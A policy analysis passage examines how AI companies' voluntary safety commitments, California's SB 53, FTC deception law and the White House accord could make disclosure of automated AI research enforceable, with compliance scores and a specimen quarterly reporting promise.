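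The one-page September accord isn't legally enforceable. President Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common way of testing models. The internal team and the outside auditor report to a committee of the company's own board. If the auditor thought the 26% figure relevant to the company's controls, the directors might hear of it, but the accord doesn't require them to tell the government.

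Outsiders can't judge whether a company has kept a commitment without knowing its terms, and some terms aren't public. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked the president to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. The framework, which supports an executive order of 2 June, was still confidential as of 9 September, the date of the letter.

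### How well companies kept them

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on the 2023 commitments. The researchers used the commitments' wording to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then scored the 16 companies on each. A company scored a point only if it had itself published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024.

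OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to describe how. Apple had also signed less than six months before the cut-off. A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything either, since OpenAI might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues criticise the design of the commitments more than the companies, because nobody created a way to monitor compliance. They suggest, among other things, that six months after making a commitment, companies should report what they have done.

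The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. This gives some support to Fist and colleagues, who want industry bodies such as the Forum to restore openness about AI development. But all six had signed in the first round, and most are very large companies, so membership may not explain their scores.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because companies had a deadline to publish their frameworks, the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That March, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, and xAI's was still a draft. Publishing a framework is also little evidence of its quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged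 from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

Companies can also technically keep a promise by choosing what to call a product. Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to users in March 2025 as an experimental release, and published a model card, a short safety report, about three weeks later. A promise to report on research automation would be at least as easy to evade through definitions, because companies don't agree on what counts as research.

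### The promise nobody has made

OpenAI's plan to keep publishing about its research automation seems to be the closest any company has come to a promise, but it includes no schedule, measure or definition. OpenAI could fulfill it by saying only that agents now do "more of the work than ever". Anthropic's risk reports have included a section on automated research, but the company doesn't appear to have committed to reporting the percentage from its index in each one.

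A promise that somebody could enforce would have to be more like this:

> Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, we will publish the percentage of our AI research and development tasks that AI models completed with only high-level human direction. We will use the method set out in our first report, and will give six months' notice before we change that method or stop publishing.

Suppose the test-case developer made this promise in January 2027, and the rise was steady from February to August. The developer would publish a figure of about 2% by the end of April and 14% by the end of July, so anyone could see the rise before it ended. Whether the developer would have to keep publishing depends on how its promise becomes a legal duty.

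### Legislators copy the practice

Legislators can more easily require what some companies already do than invent a new duty. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in 2023, the Seoul commitments spread the idea to other companies, and California's SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers from January 2026. Ziosi and her co-authors credit SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois.

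This took more than two years, enough time for the rise in the test case to happen four times. Legislators also copied the weaknesses of the voluntary frameworks. Each company had set its own thresholds, and it still does under SB 53. Companies did not commonly make disclosures about automated research when these laws were written, so legislators had no such practice to copy.

If a legislature copied the specimen promise into law, every company above the threshold would have to publish the figure, including companies that had never promised anything. No company could end the duty by giving notice. The law would also cover the test-case developer as originally described, which has made no public statement that anybody could enforce.

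Some companies would probably support a law requiring them to report on the automation of AI research. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. A company that already publishes figures has a commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same, and to want the law to use its own measure. OpenAI and Anthropic measure automation differently, so a law that used only one company's measure would give that company an advantage. Legislators could avoid this by requiring both measures at first, with the power to drop one later.

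### A company must follow what it publishes

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its frontier AI framework. The words "comply with" make following the company's own policy a legal duty. Breaking that duty carries the same maximum penalty as failing to send a required report.

If the test-case developer put the specimen promise in its framework and then failed to report for a quarter, it would break the law. But it could change the framework first, provided it published the change and a justification. The Act doesn't expressly preserve the earlier promise, and no court has decided whether the six months' notice would still apply. The Attorney General could argue that it would, because the notice clause was part of the framework when the developer decided to stop reporting. The developer would reply that it had validly deleted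 that clause along with the rest of the promise.

Publishing a justification still has some value. A developer that stopped reporting the figure just after it passed 20% would have to explain why, and journalists would ask about it. That would attract much more attention than quietly deciding not to write another blog post.

Whether a company has met its commitments can depend on how its framework is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public complaint about a framework, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, and the group said that its framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, which OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods,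 which the company didn't believe it could. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The Midas Project couldn't take the question to court under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. He apparently had not brought a case over a framework by early December, although *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026) reported that he was looking closely at OpenAI and Anthropic. An automation promise would raise the same difficulty if it referred to "significant" use of AI. The specimen avoids most of this difficulty by requiring a number on a date, though developers could still dispute what "high-level human direction" means.

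### Deception law punishes false statements

Companies in the United States have no broad legal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't caused concrete harm, as CNA explained in September 2026. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and safety claims that prove false could count as deception. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and it matters to their decisions.

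Privacy policies became enforceable largely in this way. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its promises about users' data, and a 2012 order required the company to have its privacy programme independently assessed every two years for 20 years. Facebook couldn't remove this reporting duty by editing its website. The FTC normally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can for breaching an order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had breached this one.

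This law applies less clearly to the specimen promise. If the developer left the promise on its website but stopped publishing, the FTC could call that deceptive. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to consumers, but the developer could try to show that people don't consider who designs a company's experiments when they choose a chatbot. If the developer announced that it would stop publishing and waited six months before doing so, it would not have deceived anyone. In the original test case, the developer has published nothing about the rise, so there is no false statement to punish. That would change if it had told customers that people still did nearly all its research.

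The FTC is investigating several AI companies over alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the agency confirmed the probe on 30 September and that it had begun in the summer. In October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which also relayed a report that the agency plans to seek testimony from top executives.

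Investigators might come across automation figures in these documents, but they don't appear to have asked for them. At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

States have similar laws. On 14 October, eight of them filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states' demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI could show the models were aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for younger users and would work with the states on policy.

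A court that imposed such a restriction would need to know how far OpenAI's models were improving themselves, and would probably order regular reports. However, remedies in consumer cases normally have to relate to the deception. A judge who found that OpenAI had misled parents about a chatbot might well see no connection between that and how the company develops its next model. The states could more realistically obtain reports through a settlement, which can include any lawful term both sides accept.

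Section 6(b) of the FTC's founding statute also lets the agency order companies to file "annual or special" reports on their business, conduct, practices and management, whether or not they have promised anything or deceived anyone. In January 2024 it used this power to question five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. It had used the power more broadly in the 1970s, when it made about 450 large manufacturers report their sales, profits and R&D spending for each line of business. A federal appeals court upheld that programme in 1978.

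The FTC could therefore order the test-case developer to report the share of research its models led, every year or for each quarter of a single year, even if the developer had never mentioned that figure. The agency would need a purpose within its authority, and a good one would be to find out whether automated research is giving the leading companies an advantage that new competitors can't overcome. The figures would be mostly confidential, since the statute protects trade secrets.

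The FTC might not want to require these reports. Engadget points out that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to a White House task force that seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. A later chairman could also cancel the reports. Even so, requiring them is probably the simplest way for the federal government to obtain the figure without a new law, and the idea has received little attention.

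### Signing an instrument that a regulator applies

A company can also accept a duty by signing a text that a regulator then uses. The EU's code of practice works partly this way, but signing it wouldn't oblige a company to publish or submit the share of its research that its models lead.

The EU–US Data Privacy Framework is a better model for making a promise hard to abandon. American companies don't have to join, but those that do must publicly certify every year that they follow its principles on personal data. The FTC can then treat a breach as deception. A company that leaves must still protect the data it received as a member for as long as it keeps them.

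The White House accord could use this structure, with each signatory certifying every year that it had complied and naming the auditor who had checked. If the accord included the specimen promise, a signatory that left in September would still have to report the figure for every quarter up to its departure. The FTC might not need new powers to act on a false certificate, because the certificate would be a public misstatement. However, the FTC would still have to show that the certificate mattered to consumers.

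As signed, the accord is too vague to make reporting on the automation of AI research an enforceable duty. Almost any company could truthfully certify each year that it has "internal controls". Neither the accord nor the EU's code can bind a developer that declines to sign, and a developer that wanted to keep its automation private would probably decline.

### Whether companies would promise less

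Critics of enforceable promises worry that companies will respond by promising less. If the Attorney General can demand $1 million for each breach, a company's lawyer will want to replace "we will publish" with "we may publish where appropriate". Companies might also stop announcing good practices.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 suggests that developers may keep some commitments out of the documents that the law makes enforceable. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its requirements and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This let the company keep making more ambitious commitments in the voluntary policy without all of them becoming legal duties in California. Other developers could likewise put a promise to publish figures on the automation of AI research in a voluntary document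 to avoid making it legally binding.

The retreat from the pause pledge is weaker evidence, although it came less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the company had already separated from its compliance framework. Anthropic explained the change mainly by competition, arguing that a pause by one developer would achieve little if the others carried on.

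Companies were also weakening their policies before any American law could enforce them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that let it relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The following month, Anthropic narrowed one of its stricter security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, about a week before first applying that standard to a new model. SB 53 wasn't signed until that September. Competition and the cost of compliance seem to explain these changes better than fear of enforcement.

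Defenders of enforcement can also point out that Anthropic and OpenAI published their most detailed figures yet on research automation in September 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for eight months and the FTC's probe had begun. Both companies also promised to admit evaluators. Legal risk evidently didn't deter them from disclosing this, though neither put the figures into a document that it would be legally bound to follow.

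A smaller promise that a company has to keep can also be more useful than a larger one that it can drop. Investors and governments could plan around a quarterly figure with a guaranteed notice period, which they couldn't safely do with Anthropic's pledge to pause, as it turned out. If competition is the main reason companies weaken their promises, a duty that applies to all of them removes much of that reason, because no developer falls behind the others by complying.

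The worry therefore seems justified for laws that only make companies follow their own policies, since these reward the company that promises least. It is a much weaker argument against a law that specifies what companies must report. Legislators could combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum, such as one percentage each quarter, and letting companies publish additional figures without penalties for honest mistakes in them. The FTC's subpoenas will provide some further evidence. If Anthropic and OpenAI publish less about their research in 2027 than they did in September 2026, two plausible explanations will be fear of liability and reluctance to publicize a rise in automation.
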